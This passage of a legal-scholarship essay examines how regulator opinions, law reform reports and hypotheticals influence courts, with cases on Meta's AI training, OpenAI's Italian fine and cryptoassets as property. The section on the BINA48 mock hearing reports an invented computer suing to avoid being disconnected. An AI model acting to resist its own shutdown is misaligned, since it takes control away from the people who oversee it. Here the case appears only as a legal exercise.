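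*An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General on the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla, 2016) examines cases in which someone asked the Court to annul an EU measure. The Court was about 67% more likely to annul the measure if the advocate general had recommended annulment.

The estimate may not show causation, because the advocate general and the judges read the same file and know the same precedents. Suppose that in 100 cases the judges would annul 50 measures whatever anyone advised. An advocate general who predicts their decisions correctly 90% of the time will recommend annulment in 45 of those 50 cases and in 5 of the others. The Court will then annul 90% of the measures it is advised to annul and 10% of the others, even though the advice changed nothing. Researchers can control for factors such as the subject of a case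 or who brought it, but cannot fully measure the strength of the legal arguments. Unlike publication in the Irish Wikipedia experiment, an advocate general's recommendation is not assigned at random.

The study also concerns advice written for a particular dispute, after both sides have argued. Even if the whole effect were causal, it would be weak evidence of how much an opinion written years before anyone sues influences courts.

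### AI training in Cologne

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 allows a more direct test. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for Meta, asked the Board how the GDPR applies to AI models, including whether a developer can rely on its "legitimate interest" to train a model on personal data without asking for consent. The Board answered on 17 December.

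The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that a company can rely on legitimate interest to use personal data in AI models if it passes a three-step test. The interest must be legitimate, the use of the data must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The last step depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the use. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* lists some of the Board's criteria for judging this, including whether the data were already public. The Board's opinion gives few firm answers. Bird & Bird's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in it.

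Meta returned to the Irish regulator with a revised plan to train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After consulting its counterparts, the regulator recommended further safeguards, and Meta adopted measures including a right to object and steps to remove identifying details. A German consumer organisation then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, which was due to start on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May, after a summary review in urgent proceedings. The opinion had by then helped to change the facts the judges had to assess.

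The court cited the Board's opinion repeatedly, but depended on it more for some conclusions than for others. It could have reached its conclusion on whether Meta had a legitimate interest without the opinion, because it also relied on a 2024 EU Court of Justice ruling that commercial interests can count, and on commentators, who almost all agreed.

The consumer organisation used the opinion to argue against Meta on necessity, citing the Board's suggestion that developers consider anonymised or synthetic data. The judges found no sufficiently reliable alternative. They reasoned that if the law permits AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, courts cannot attach conditions that no developer could meet. Both sides could therefore find support in the opinion, so the court had to decide between them.

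The Board's criteria mattered more when the judges considered what users could expect. The judges looked at whether the posts were public, how users were connected to Meta, what privacy settings it offered and whether users had supplied the data themselves. They concluded that users could expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the date on which Meta had originally planned to begin, so this point went against Meta for older posts. At the hearing, the Hamburg privacy regulator applied the same law but preferred a cut-off of 27 May 2025. The criteria structured the judges' analysis, as the category thesis predicts, but did not determine which date they chose.

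Meta still won on the older posts, largely because users could object or make their posts private. The judges saw no reason in urgent proceedings to reject safeguards that, in their words, the Board had developed over several months with Meta's project in view. This is the strongest sign of influence in the judgment, but the judges seem to have confused the Board's role with the Irish regulator's. The Board had answered general questions, while the Irish regulator, by the court's own account of the facts, had reviewed Meta's plan and recommended changes.

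The opinion did not cover one of the hardest issues, special category data, which includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation (A&O Shearman, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*). The GDPR bans processing such data unless an exception applies. Some of the posts would reveal such data about people other than the author, and the exception for data that people make public themselves does not cover that data.

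The Cologne judges had to work from binding cases alone. They drew on a 2019 EU Court ruling on search engines and held that the ban would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. They were not entirely sure of this, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, and left open whether to ask the EU Court in the main proceedings.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also came up in scholarship before the case. It bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent, and two German commentators had argued that this ban covers pooling data to train AI. The judges saw some force in the argument but held that the ban covers only the deliberate linking of data about the same person.

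In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025) argues that the court gave too much weight to another document, a one-page press release that the Irish regulator published the night before the hearing about its review of Meta's plans. The release cited no GDPR provision. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges said they would probably have to agree with the regulator. According to them, the judges also indicated that the plan clearly broke the Digital Markets Act, then decided the opposite the next day. Their account is hard to check because the official minutes run to only three pages, and one of the two was involved on the consumer organisation's side. In the written judgment, the court does say that it considered itself in agreement with the Irish regulator, whose views it knew from the Hamburg regulator's account.

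If Pesch is right, the regulator's current attitude influenced the judges more than the Board's detailed opinion did. The judgment then influenced the Hamburg regulator, which had announced at the hearing that it would start urgent proceedings against Meta but dropped the plan after the ruling for the sake of a consistent European position.

Courts have rarely tested the ruling directly since. A Dutch foundation asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the same training, but the court dismissed the application in August 2025 because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency. It did not decide whether the Cologne court or the Board had read the GDPR correctly.

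### A fine annulled in Rome

An older opinion of the Board had a much clearer effect on an AI case. In November 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT after finding, among other things, that the company had begun training its models without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but the Irish regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way.

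Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU base leads on cross-border cases. The regulation has no explicit rule for a company that acquires that base during an investigation. In Opinion 8/2019, issued at the request of the French and Swedish regulators more than three years before ChatGPT was released, the European Data Protection Board said that the pending case should move to the new lead regulator.

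The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on this ground. It accepted that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law but called it an authoritative guide for judges and officials. Both sides had based their arguments on it. The Garante said that the opinion covered only continuing violations and that OpenAI's were already complete. It cited a passage in which the Board said the problem "mainly" concerned continuing violations. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and treated a pending case as transferable until the regulator makes its final decision.

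The opinion was decisive here because the regulation itself does not address the point. The judge even examined a single adverb in the opinion, as courts do with statutes. Another judge might have reached the same result from the aims of the one-stop-shop, but this one did not try to do so without the opinion.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, object that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, because Ireland's authority comes from the company's Irish base, which did not exist then. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU base. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all of those cases could collapse. This point about the gap in enforcement is stronger than their other criticism, that the court dropped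 the distinction between finished and continuing violations without examining it. That criticism is too harsh, since the judge gave reasons for rejecting the distinction.

The court did not rule on whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. It decided the case on the basis of a procedural opinion written before generative AI became a mass product. It declared all the other grounds of appeal "absorbed", according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, so it never reached the question that the Board had considered in Opinion 28/2024, and that opinion on AI models played no part in the result.

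Companies have little chance to contest such opinions when the Board issues them. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul a different one, on making users choose between paying and accepting targeted advertising. The court dismissed the challenge because the opinion had no binding legal effects on third parties, according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal against EU privacy watchdogs’ ‘consent or pay’ opinion rejected* (2025). However, the Court of Justice confirmed in February 2026 that companies can directly challenge the Board's binding decisions, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026).

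*Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* criticizes how easily the Board's theoretically non-binding guidance becomes law in practice. The Rome ruling supports that criticism, though there the guidance helped the company. A party that thinks the Board is wrong must wait for a regulator or court to apply the opinion, then argue against it in that case. The national court can ask the Court of Justice for a binding interpretation, and Christakis and Monga suggest one may be needed on the question the Rome court decided.

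## Law reform reports and expert legal statements

A law reform commission studies an area of law, often for several years, and recommends changes that ministers and judges are free to ignore. Unlike the regulators on the European Data Protection Board, it cannot fine companies under the law it interprets. Groups of lawyers also publish expert legal statements, in which they set out what they think the law already is, without proposing changes.

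### From consultation to draft bill

Parliament created the Law Commission of England and Wales in 1965 to review the law and recommend reforms. A chair and four other commissioners lead about 83 staff. The Commission chooses some projects itself, and ministers refer others to it. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), it received around 500 responses suggesting nearly 200 topics for its latest programme. It chose ten projects, including product liability and automated decision-making by public bodies.

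The staff first talk informally to specialists and define the project's scope. They then publish a consultation paper with provisional proposals, and anyone may respond. After analysing the responses, the commissioners agree a final policy. If the policy needs legislation, parliamentary counsel, the government lawyers who write statutes, draft a bill. The final report usually contains that bill, an analysis of the responses and an assessment of the reform's likely impact.

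Law reform consultations reach people whom a court would never hear. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2011-12* (2012) describes a consultation on adult social care in which staff attended 72 events in just over four months, including a workshop with deafblind people and their carers. A judge hears the parties and perhaps a few interveners, all arguing about one set of facts. But nobody cross-examines the people who respond to a consultation.

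A finished bill still needs time in Parliament, which is limited. Parliament has a special procedure, first tested in 2009, for Law Commission bills that the main parties support in principle, and twelve bills have followed it. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, must report to Parliament every year on what the government has done with the Commission's recommendations.

### What the figures count

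By 31 March 2026 the Commission had published 262 law reform reports. It sorts them by what happened next.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented in whole or in part | 171 | 65% |
| Accepted, awaiting implementation | 25 | 10% |
| Accepted, but will not be implemented | 6 | 2% |
| Awaiting a government response | 19 | 7% |
| Rejected | 31 | 12% |
| Superseded | 11 | 4% |

(The categories add up to 263, one more than the total.) Leaving out the 44 reports still awaiting a response or implementation raises the implementation rate to about 78%. But the Commission counts a report as implemented even if Parliament enacted only part of it, and also counts reports still being implemented. The rate also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. It includes the 1997 advice on computer evidence, which critics connect with the wrongful convictions of Post Office workers.

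More importantly, the rate measures what governments and legislatures did. A report may have been implemented without ever mattering in a lawsuit, or may have changed the law through the courts despite being rejected. The Commission's 2010 report on the illegality defence is an example of the latter. It dealt with people who sue over a transaction involving their own illegal conduct. The commissioners thought the courts should improve the law themselves for most such claims, and they proposed a statute only for trusts. The government rejected that proposal in 2012, so the report counts as a failure in the table.

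Four years later, the UK Supreme Court rewrote the defence in *Patel v Mirza*. Patel had paid Mirza £620,000 to bet on a share price using inside information. The bet never took place, and the court let Patel recover the money. Lord Toulson's leading judgment replaced a rigid rule with an inquiry into the purpose of the law the claimant had broken and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. He discussed the Commission's papers at length, but he had also chaired the Commission from 2002 to 2006 and drew on foreign judgments and academic criticism of the old rule, so nobody can say how much the published report added to what he already thought. The Commission recognises that courts can implement its work, and notes that case law has put into effect some of its 2003 and 2004 recommendations on compulsory purchase, the power of public authorities to buy land without the owner's consent.

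Citation counts come closer to measuring use by judges. In 2011 the Law Commission found 310 citations of its work in UK judgments and 38 in judgments from other common-law jurisdictions. The 2025–26 report gives no equivalent figure where it discusses how the Commission measures success, but it says staff still note such citations. It does give a count for Parliament, where the Commission's name appeared 195 times in the official record in 2025–26, compared with 65 in 2011.

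The 310 citations include very different kinds of use. One judge may use a report to learn what problem a statute was meant to solve, which is part of interpreting binding authority. Another may adopt a report's answer to a question that no statute or precedent settles, and a third may cite the report only to disagree with it. The total also leaves out cases where a report influenced a judge who didn't cite it. To find out how the reports affected rulings, one has to read the judgments on a particular question.

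### Is a bitcoin property?

The documents and rulings on cryptoassets form an unusually complete sequence. The legal question was whether a bitcoin can be property. The answer matters because an owner can assert property rights against anyone, while a contractual right binds only the people who agreed to it. If a thief passes stolen property on, the owner can ask a court to freeze it and order its return. If a company holding the property goes bankrupt, the owner generally comes ahead of the company's creditors.

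English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property (property other than land). A thing in possession is a physical object, such as a watch. A thing in action is a right, such as a debt, that its owner can enforce by suing someone. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), Lord Justice Fry wrote that the law "knows no tertium quid [third thing] between the two". A bitcoin exists as an entry in a ledger shared by many computers. It is not a physical object, and its owner has no one to sue because nobody has promised them anything. If Fry's remark was a complete statement of the law, a bitcoin was not property.

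The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019) offered an answer to a legal question on which its four drafters, all barristers, knew of no authoritative decision in any common-law country. The taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Chancellor of the High Court, had published a consultation paper in May 2019 and received more than 140 written responses.

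They began with a test from *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth*, a 1965 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest UK court. Lord Wilberforce had said there that a right must meet four criteria before the law can treat it as property:

1. It must be definable. The public data on the ledger, read under the system's rules, define each cryptoasset.
2. Third parties must be able to identify it. Anyone with access to the network can do so from the same data.
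3. Third parties must be capable of taking it over. The holder of a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, can transfer the asset to someone else.
4. It must have some degree of permanence or stability. A cryptoasset lasts until its holder spends it, much as a debt lasts until the debtor repays it.

The fourth criterion needed the most defence. The network may still revise the last hour or so of bitcoin transactions, and users who disagree about the rules can split a system in two. The drafters still thought an established system was stable enough, because conventional assets can also decay or disappear.

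The drafters answered Fry by arguing that *Colonial Bank* did not concern the limits of property. Everyone in the case agreed that the disputed company shares were property, and the judges had only to decide whether they were "things in action" under a bankruptcy statute. Fry's remark about a third category was therefore obiter. He and the House of Lords had also used "thing in action" very broadly, to cover any property that nobody can physically possess. A court could put bitcoin under that broad label or recognise a new category, and the drafters saw no need to choose. They concluded that the law should in principle treat cryptoassets as property in either case.

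Courts have also been reluctant to treat pure information as property, because any number of people can use a copy of it at once. The drafters replied that a bitcoin's value lies in the power to make a transfer that the network will accept. The ledger prevents the holder from spending the same coin twice, so copying the data does not produce a second coin.

### The first ruling to use the statement

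Vos launched the statement on 18 November 2019 and called it a "watershed for English Law", according to Trowers & Hamlins' *UKJT issues legal statement on the Status of Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts*. A High Court judge used it 25 days later in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), a judgment dated 13 December 2019 but kept under reporting restrictions until January. Hackers had encrypted a company's computers and demanded a ransom. The company's insurer paid US$950,000 in bitcoin, traced 96 of the coins to an address linked to the Bitfinex exchange, and asked for a proprietary injunction, which stops anyone from disposing of an asset while a court decides who owns it.

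Mr Justice Bryan could make that order only if the coins were property. He went through the four *Ainsworth* criteria, agreed with the taskforce that bitcoin meets them, and adopted its reasoning on *Colonial Bank*. Mondaq's *Into the unknown* reports that he found the analysis compelling. Quest and Jones write in *Cryptoassets and smart contracts legal statement gets its first outing in court* that this was the first decision to refer to the statement. Quest was one of the statement's four drafters.

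This is a strong case under the first three questions of the test for influence. The statement was available, the judge said he was using it, and it supplied his answer to the hardest objection. Without the borrowed passage, the judgment would have no detailed reply to Fry.

The statement's effect looks more modest on the fourth question, what would have happened without it. In *Vorotyntseva v Money-4* (2018) and *Robertson v Persons Unknown* (July 2019), High Court judges had already frozen cryptocurrency on the assumption that it was property, though Simmons & Simmons' *Cryptoassets are property* notes that neither considered the issue in depth. In Singapore, the trial judge in the *Quoine* dispute over automated trades had found in 2019 that cryptocurrencies meet the *Ainsworth* criteria, which nobody in that case had disputed. English courts had also treated milk quotas and carbon emissions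 allowances as property, although these do not fit neatly into the traditional categories either. The insurer would very probably have got its injunction even without the taskforce. The statement changed the reasoning by giving the judge a complete argument for what earlier High Court judges had assumed.

The hearing was also an easy test of the statement, because the hackers were not there to argue that bitcoin is not property. CMS's *English High Court rules in cyber insurance case that cryptoassets are property* warns that the ruling was interim, made without a full trial. Some of the statement's more controversial points did not come up. For instance, the drafters thought that a person who buys stolen bitcoin in good faith may own it, because each transfer destroys the old cryptoasset and creates a new one, but no such buyer was in court to argue this.

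In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia*, a New Zealand case decided in April 2020, the customers and creditors of a failed cryptocurrency exchange disagreed about who should get its remaining coins. After hearing lawyers for both groups, the judge drew on the taskforce's statement and on *AA*, and held that the coins were property that the exchange held on trust for its customers. This ruling was better evidence of the statement's quality than *AA* because the creditors had a strong reason to attack the statement.

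It is hard to know how much of the statement's influence came from the people behind it. Vos was one of the most senior judges in England, and another High Court judge was a member of the taskforce. Vos wrote in the foreword that it was not his role as a judge, or the taskforce's, to endorse the contents. A judge reading the statement might still have taken the two judges' involvement as a sign that senior colleagues would not object. The taskforce used a similar format for its July 2026 statement on AI harms.

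### From the courts to an Act

The courts had developed much of the relevant reasoning by the time the Law Commission made its recommendations, but the Commission had already proposed at least one of the ideas itself. Its consultation paper of July 2022 proposed rivalrousness as a criterion. A cryptoasset is "rivalrous" if one person's use of it prevents others from using it in the same way. Seven months later, in *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (February 2023), the Court of Appeal considered whether the developers of bitcoin software might owe duties to people who have lost access to their coins. *Three Months On* (Vora, 2026) gives the court too much credit when it lists rivalrousness among the ideas that the later legislation took from this judgment.

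In its final report of June 2023, the Commission concluded that the common law had "clearly moved" towards a third category of personal property. It recommended a short statute that would confirm this and leave the details to judges. It consulted on a draft in February 2024 and published a final version in July, and the government introduced the bill on 11 September.

The next day, the High Court gave judgment in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, brought by a man who had lost cryptocurrency in a fraud. After a trial, the judge held that Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar, is property in the third category. The claim still failed, mainly because the man could not trace his coins through later transactions. The bill was one day old and had no legal force, so the judge must have classified Tether under the common law. Vora treats the case as the first practical demonstration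 of the Act, but it is better evidence that the courts could have recognised the third category without Parliament.

The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 became law on 2 December 2025. Its operative section provides that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. It does not classify bitcoin or anything else as property. *Crypto and conversion*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, answers "maybe, but it’s not certain yet" to the question of whether digital assets are a third category. The Act removes Fry's objection and leaves judges to decide, as before, which things qualify as property.

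The Commission's categories have since appeared in criminal law. In *R v Lakeman* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that gold pieces in the online game RuneScape are property that someone can steal. It observed that the gold pieces meet the *Ainsworth* criteria and the Commission's definition of rivalrousness. But the judges stressed that they were not making those private-law criteria a requirement for theft, so by their own account their conclusion did not depend on the Commission's definition.

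### A stolen fortune and an old precedent

Mr Justice Cotter's High Court judgment of 10 March 2026 in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* showed the Act's limits. The claimant owned 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million during the proceedings. He kept the private key on an offline device with a six-digit PIN, but anyone who knew his 24-word recovery phrase could recreate the wallet elsewhere. In August 2023 someone moved the coins. The claimant alleges that his estranged wife, alone or with her sister, obtained the phrase by secretly recording him. His wife denies involvement, and no trial has taken place.

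He sued for conversion, the strict-liability wrong of treating another person's goods as one's own. His wife's lawyer accepted that bitcoin is property but argued that conversion covers only physical objects. The House of Lords had said so in *OBG v Allan* (2007). In that case, receivers acting in good faith had taken over a company under an invalid appointment, and the company sought compensation for the value of its contracts. The Law Lords refused, by three votes to two, to extend conversion to contractual rights.

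The claimant's lawyer replied that *OBG* had not considered a third category of property, and that the Act gave the court a safe basis for extending conversion to bitcoin. He cited decisions from the United States, Canada and New Zealand that had applied conversion to digital assets. Cotter struck out the claim. He held that the reasoning in *OBG* did not allow for a third category and that he had to follow it, even if the Supreme Court might later change the rule.

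The taskforce and the Commission had both predicted this ruling. The 2019 statement describes conversion as limited to tangible property, and the Commission concluded in 2023 that existing law does not allow a conversion claim over a third-category thing. Cotter quoted the Commission at length, but its prediction did not produce the result, because *OBG* would have bound him even if the Commission had written nothing. The foreign judgments and the arguments for reform could not displace that precedent.

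The High Court judgment also shows how judges can rely on what law reformers do not recommend. In *OBG*, Lord Hoffmann had supported his conclusion by noting that a 1971 law reform report made several recommendations about conversion but none to extend it to intangible rights. Lord Walker had added that Parliament should make any such reform, after the Commission had considered it. In *Yuen*, Cotter observed that the Commission had now studied the subject comprehensively and had not recommended extending conversion or reversing *OBG*. This is a harsh reading of the Commission's restraint, because the Commission had found good policy reasons for an extension in its consultation paper. In its final report, it left part of the problem to the courts by suggesting that judges could develop a separate wrong that borrows some elements of conversion.

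That suggestion had some effect. Cotter said that striking out the conversion claim did not rule out a new cause of action of the kind the Commission had described. When he asked the wife's lawyer how such a claim could come before a court, she answered that it should not. But he doubted that a new cause of action was needed, partly because a 2012 ruling on stolen carbon allowances had already let an owner bring a different kind of claim against a person who dealt with intangible property while suspecting it was stolen.

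A textbook had a more immediate influence on the case. The claimant wanted to add a claim for causing loss by unlawful means, which normally requires a wrong against a third party. His wife's lawyer objected that there was no third party. Cotter had been reading *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, which discusses whether the law could recognise a two-party version, and he raised the passage at the hearing. The lawyer withdrew her objection. The passage did not establish that such a claim exists, and the textbook sets out strong objections to it. Without the passage, though, the lawyer might have persuaded the judge to exclude the argument.

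The claimant can still try to recover his bitcoin or its value. Cotter allowed claims based on unjust enrichment, breach of confidence and a constructive trust to proceed, and refused to strike out the request for a declaration of ownership. He said it would offend the common understanding of property rights if the claimant proved the theft and got nothing back.

### Electronic signatures

In 2001 the Commission advised the government that most statutes requiring a signature did not need to be changed to allow electronic signatures. A court could ask whether the person's conduct would indicate to a reasonable observer that they intended to authenticate the document. Typing a name or clicking a button on a website could be enough.

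A judge considered that advice in *J Pereira Fernandes v Mehta* (2006). A company director had emailed an offer of a personal guarantee, which the Statute of Frauds 1677 makes unenforceable without a signature. He had not typed his name in the message, but his email address appeared automatically at the top. The judge referred to the Commission's functional question with approval and held that the address was not a signature, because nobody had put it there to authenticate the offer. He also relied on nineteenth-century cases about names that appear incidentally in a document. Those cases could have supported the same result, so the advice probably made the old rule easier to apply to email without changing the outcome.

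Businesses remained unsure, and in September 2019 the Commission published a fuller report. It concluded that an electronic signature can validly execute a document, including a deed, if the signer intends to authenticate it and meets any other formal requirements. Later that month, in *Neocleous v Rees*, a judge enforced an agreement to settle a dispute over land beside Windermere. The solicitor's name was in a footer that the email software added to every message. The judge treated it as a signature because someone had chosen to set up the footer and the recipient would have taken it as one. *Mehta* also concerned text inserted by software but had the opposite result, which suggests that a test based on apparent intention can guide judges without settling close cases.

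In *Hudson v Hathway* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that a man had signed emails about his share of a house by typing "Lee" at the end. By then, the court could draw on two decades of Law Commission work and a series of earlier cases. English judges had accepted a signature on a telegram as early as 1870. The rulings therefore likely match the Commission's view in large part because judges reached the same conclusion independently.

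The 2019 report may have mattered more outside court. The government endorsed its conclusion in March 2020, just before the pandemic made it difficult to sign documents in person. A company that trusts the report and signs its contracts electronically is less likely to end up in a dispute about whether they are valid. If that happens often, the report's success leaves fewer rulings that could show its influence. It also changes the facts of the remaining cases, because a judge is more likely to accept a typed name as a signature when other people already do.

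### Automated vehicles

Legislation has gone further on automated vehicles than in any of the previous examples, and the courts have played a much smaller part. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission published three consultation papers between 2018 and 2020, followed by a joint report with 75 recommendations in January 2022. Parliament enacted the core of their scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024.

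Older road traffic law assumes that a vehicle has a driver who can be prosecuted for driving it badly. If a car steers itself while someone sits behind the wheel, a court applying that law would have to decide whether the person is still driving. The Commissions proposed a new role, the "user-in-charge". While an authorised car is driving itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must be fit to take over when the car signals. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives.

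This is good evidence for the category thesis. The Commissions devised the role of user-in-charge, so judges could not have found it in earlier cases, and the Act now requires courts to use it. A judge working only from precedent might have stretched the word "driver" to cover the person in the seat, or held no one liable, but neither approach would have produced a licensed company with continuing duties.

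The immunity applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and ministers said in 2025 that they planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no court can yet have applied the immunity to a real crash. When one does, it will have to interpret some of the Act's broader language. For example, the safety principles behind authorisation must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not settle how to compare such drivers with a car that avoids most human errors but occasionally makes one that no human would.

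## Hypothetical cases in moot courts and in judges' remarks

Lawyers can also test a legal rule by inventing a case and arguing about it. In a moot, usually a student exercise, two sides argue the law on agreed facts before people acting as judges. A mock trial adds witnesses and evidence, and often a jury. A judicial hypothetical is an imagined case that a judge puts to a lawyer at a hearing or describes in a written opinion, usually to see how far a proposed rule would reach.

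What a later court can do with an invented case depends mainly on who was speaking.

| Form | Who speaks | What a later court can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Moot | Students or lawyers, before people acting as judges | Read it like an article, if anyone published it |
| Mock trial | The same people, plus witnesses and often a jury | The same, since the verdict has no legal force |
| Hypothetical at a hearing | A real judge questioning a lawyer | Treat it as a clue to that judge's thinking, because it is not part of the judgment |
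| Hypothetical in an opinion | A real judge writing for the majority, concurring or dissenting | Cite it as persuasive authority, unless the court needed it to decide the case |

### The BINA48 hearing

On 16 September 2003, lawyers at the International Bar Association's conference in San Francisco held a mock hearing about a computer that wanted to stay switched on. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, reported that the participants assumed computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020 and asked what a lawyer should do if a computer sought legal advice.

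The invented client, BINA48, was a computer that answered customer-service calls for the fictional Exabit Corporation. Exabit had trained it to empathise with callers and pass for human, and it had earned more than $10,000 by doing online research on the side. When BINA48 learned that Exabit planned to disconnect it, it emailed a lawyer for help. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite-radio entrepreneur, asked the mock court for a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the computer running until a full trial. BINA48's side argued that a computer intelligent enough to show initiative deserves rights. Exabit's side answered that a computer can only simulate feelings.

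Joseph McMenamin, who played the judge, refused the injunction without settling that dispute. According to Natale (2007), he did not think the legislature had given computers standing (here, the right to sue at all), and he doubted "very much" that a court could do so alone. He put his ruling on hold to allow an appeal.

This reasoning depended little on the details about AI. A year later, in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit that a lawyer had filed in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of sonar. The judges held that Congress could let animals sue but had not done so in the statutes the lawyer relied on. There is no sign that they had heard of BINA48. McMenamin and the appeals judges both started from the idea that legislatures decide who may sue. If a court dismisses an AI plaintiff's suit for the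 same reason, the similarity to McMenamin's ruling will be weak evidence of influence.

The ruling was taken up only in other invented cases. Fonseca-Klein (2006) defended Exabit when the Terasem Movement, an organisation in Florida, staged the dispute again in December 2005. A year later, *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48* made the computer the defendant in an imaginary Alabama contract dispute, and its case file lists McMenamin's decision under "legal authority or precedent". Natale's file for a further mock case adds that the California Supreme Court ruled against the computer on appeal, which never happened. A hurried lawyer who found only the later files might mistake the cases for real precedent.

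No published judgment appears to rely on the reasoning of a moot or mock trial, about AI or anything else. Lawyers have little reason to cite one, because they can directly cite any statute or precedent behind the winning argument, and a court has no reason to give weight to an argument that rested only on the speaker's skill. A moot could still influence a ruling in a way that nobody could detect from the judgment. Practising judges often preside over student moots, and one of them could later face in court a question that a student had already argued in front of her.

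### Mooting as training

Moots could have more influence through their participants. The two best-known international competitions are the Vis moot, which simulates a dispute over an international sale of goods, and the Jessup moot, which simulates a dispute between states before the International Court of Justice. Many former competitors become lawyers and arbitrators, and some become judges.

There seems to be no study that measures whether mooting changes how participants later argue or decide cases. The "moot court model" in the Irish Wikipedia study is not about the effects of mooting. The Manne economics courses did shift judges' votes, but they promoted one school of thought to sitting judges, whereas a moot team has to write arguments for both sides. Mooting is therefore more likely to teach students how to divide a problem into issues than which answer to prefer, which fits the category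 thesis better than any claim about results. However, law schools teach most of the same divisions in ordinary classes, so a former mooter's habits may not come from the moot. A researcher could make some progress by comparing the later careers of Jessup teams that narrowly qualified for the international rounds with those of teams that narrowly missed.

### Brandeis on the next wiretap

Judges' own hypotheticals leave a better record, because later judges can cite them. The best-known American example comes from *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which federal agents had tapped the telephones of a bootlegging ring near Seattle. Five justices held that this was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, because the agents had not entered the suspects' homes or offices or taken any physical object.

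Justice Louis Brandeis, who had co-written the 1890 article on privacy, dissented. He warned that more inventions like wiretapping would follow. He thought the government might someday reproduce private papers in court without removing them from a drawer, and might even find ways to explore unexpressed thoughts.

Brandeis used the prediction to attack the majority's rule. If the Fourth Amendment covers only physical entry, the government can avoid it whenever someone invents a way to watch or listen from outside. This argument did not depend on which machine came next, so it did not go out of date when the technology changed. But as a dissent it had even less formal weight than an obiter remark by the majority, since the Court had rejected its conclusion.

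The Court reached that conclusion in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public telephone booth. It held that the recording was a search even though nobody had entered the booth. The majority explained that the Court's decisions since *Olmstead* had already eroded that ruling. Lower courts took their test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence, under which the question is whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Brandeis had argued for a similar change of focus, from where the agents stood to what they learned. So had Justice Pierce Butler, who also dissented in *Olmstead* and who relied not on predictions but on the ground that a telephone conversation belongs to the people having it.

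In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The device was crude, and the government argued that it revealed nothing intimate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the Court's rule had to take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. His method was close to Brandeis's, except that he considered only machines that already existed or were being built. He drew the rule from the traditional protection of the home, so the resemblance does not show that he needed Brandeis's dissent.

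In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records from his mobile companies without a full warrant, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search. Near the end of the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts cited Brandeis's "famous dissent" for the Court's duty to keep the progress of science from eroding the Fourth Amendment. He had already given his reasons by then, and they support the conclusion without the citation.

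Other judges' remarks mattered more to the reasoning in *Carpenter*. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents had fixed a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days. The majority called this a search because the agents had physically interfered with the car. Five justices, in two concurrences, added that tracking someone's movements for so long invades privacy even if nobody touches the car. Roberts relied on those concurrences to say that a majority of the Court had already recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of a person's movements. No earlier holding had established this, so his argument would have a serious gap without them. The concurrences also addressed nearly the same problem as *Carpenter*, only six years earlier. Brandeis, writing 90 years before *Carpenter*, gave a general reason for vigilance, which is harder to rely on in a close case but also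 harder to prove wrong.

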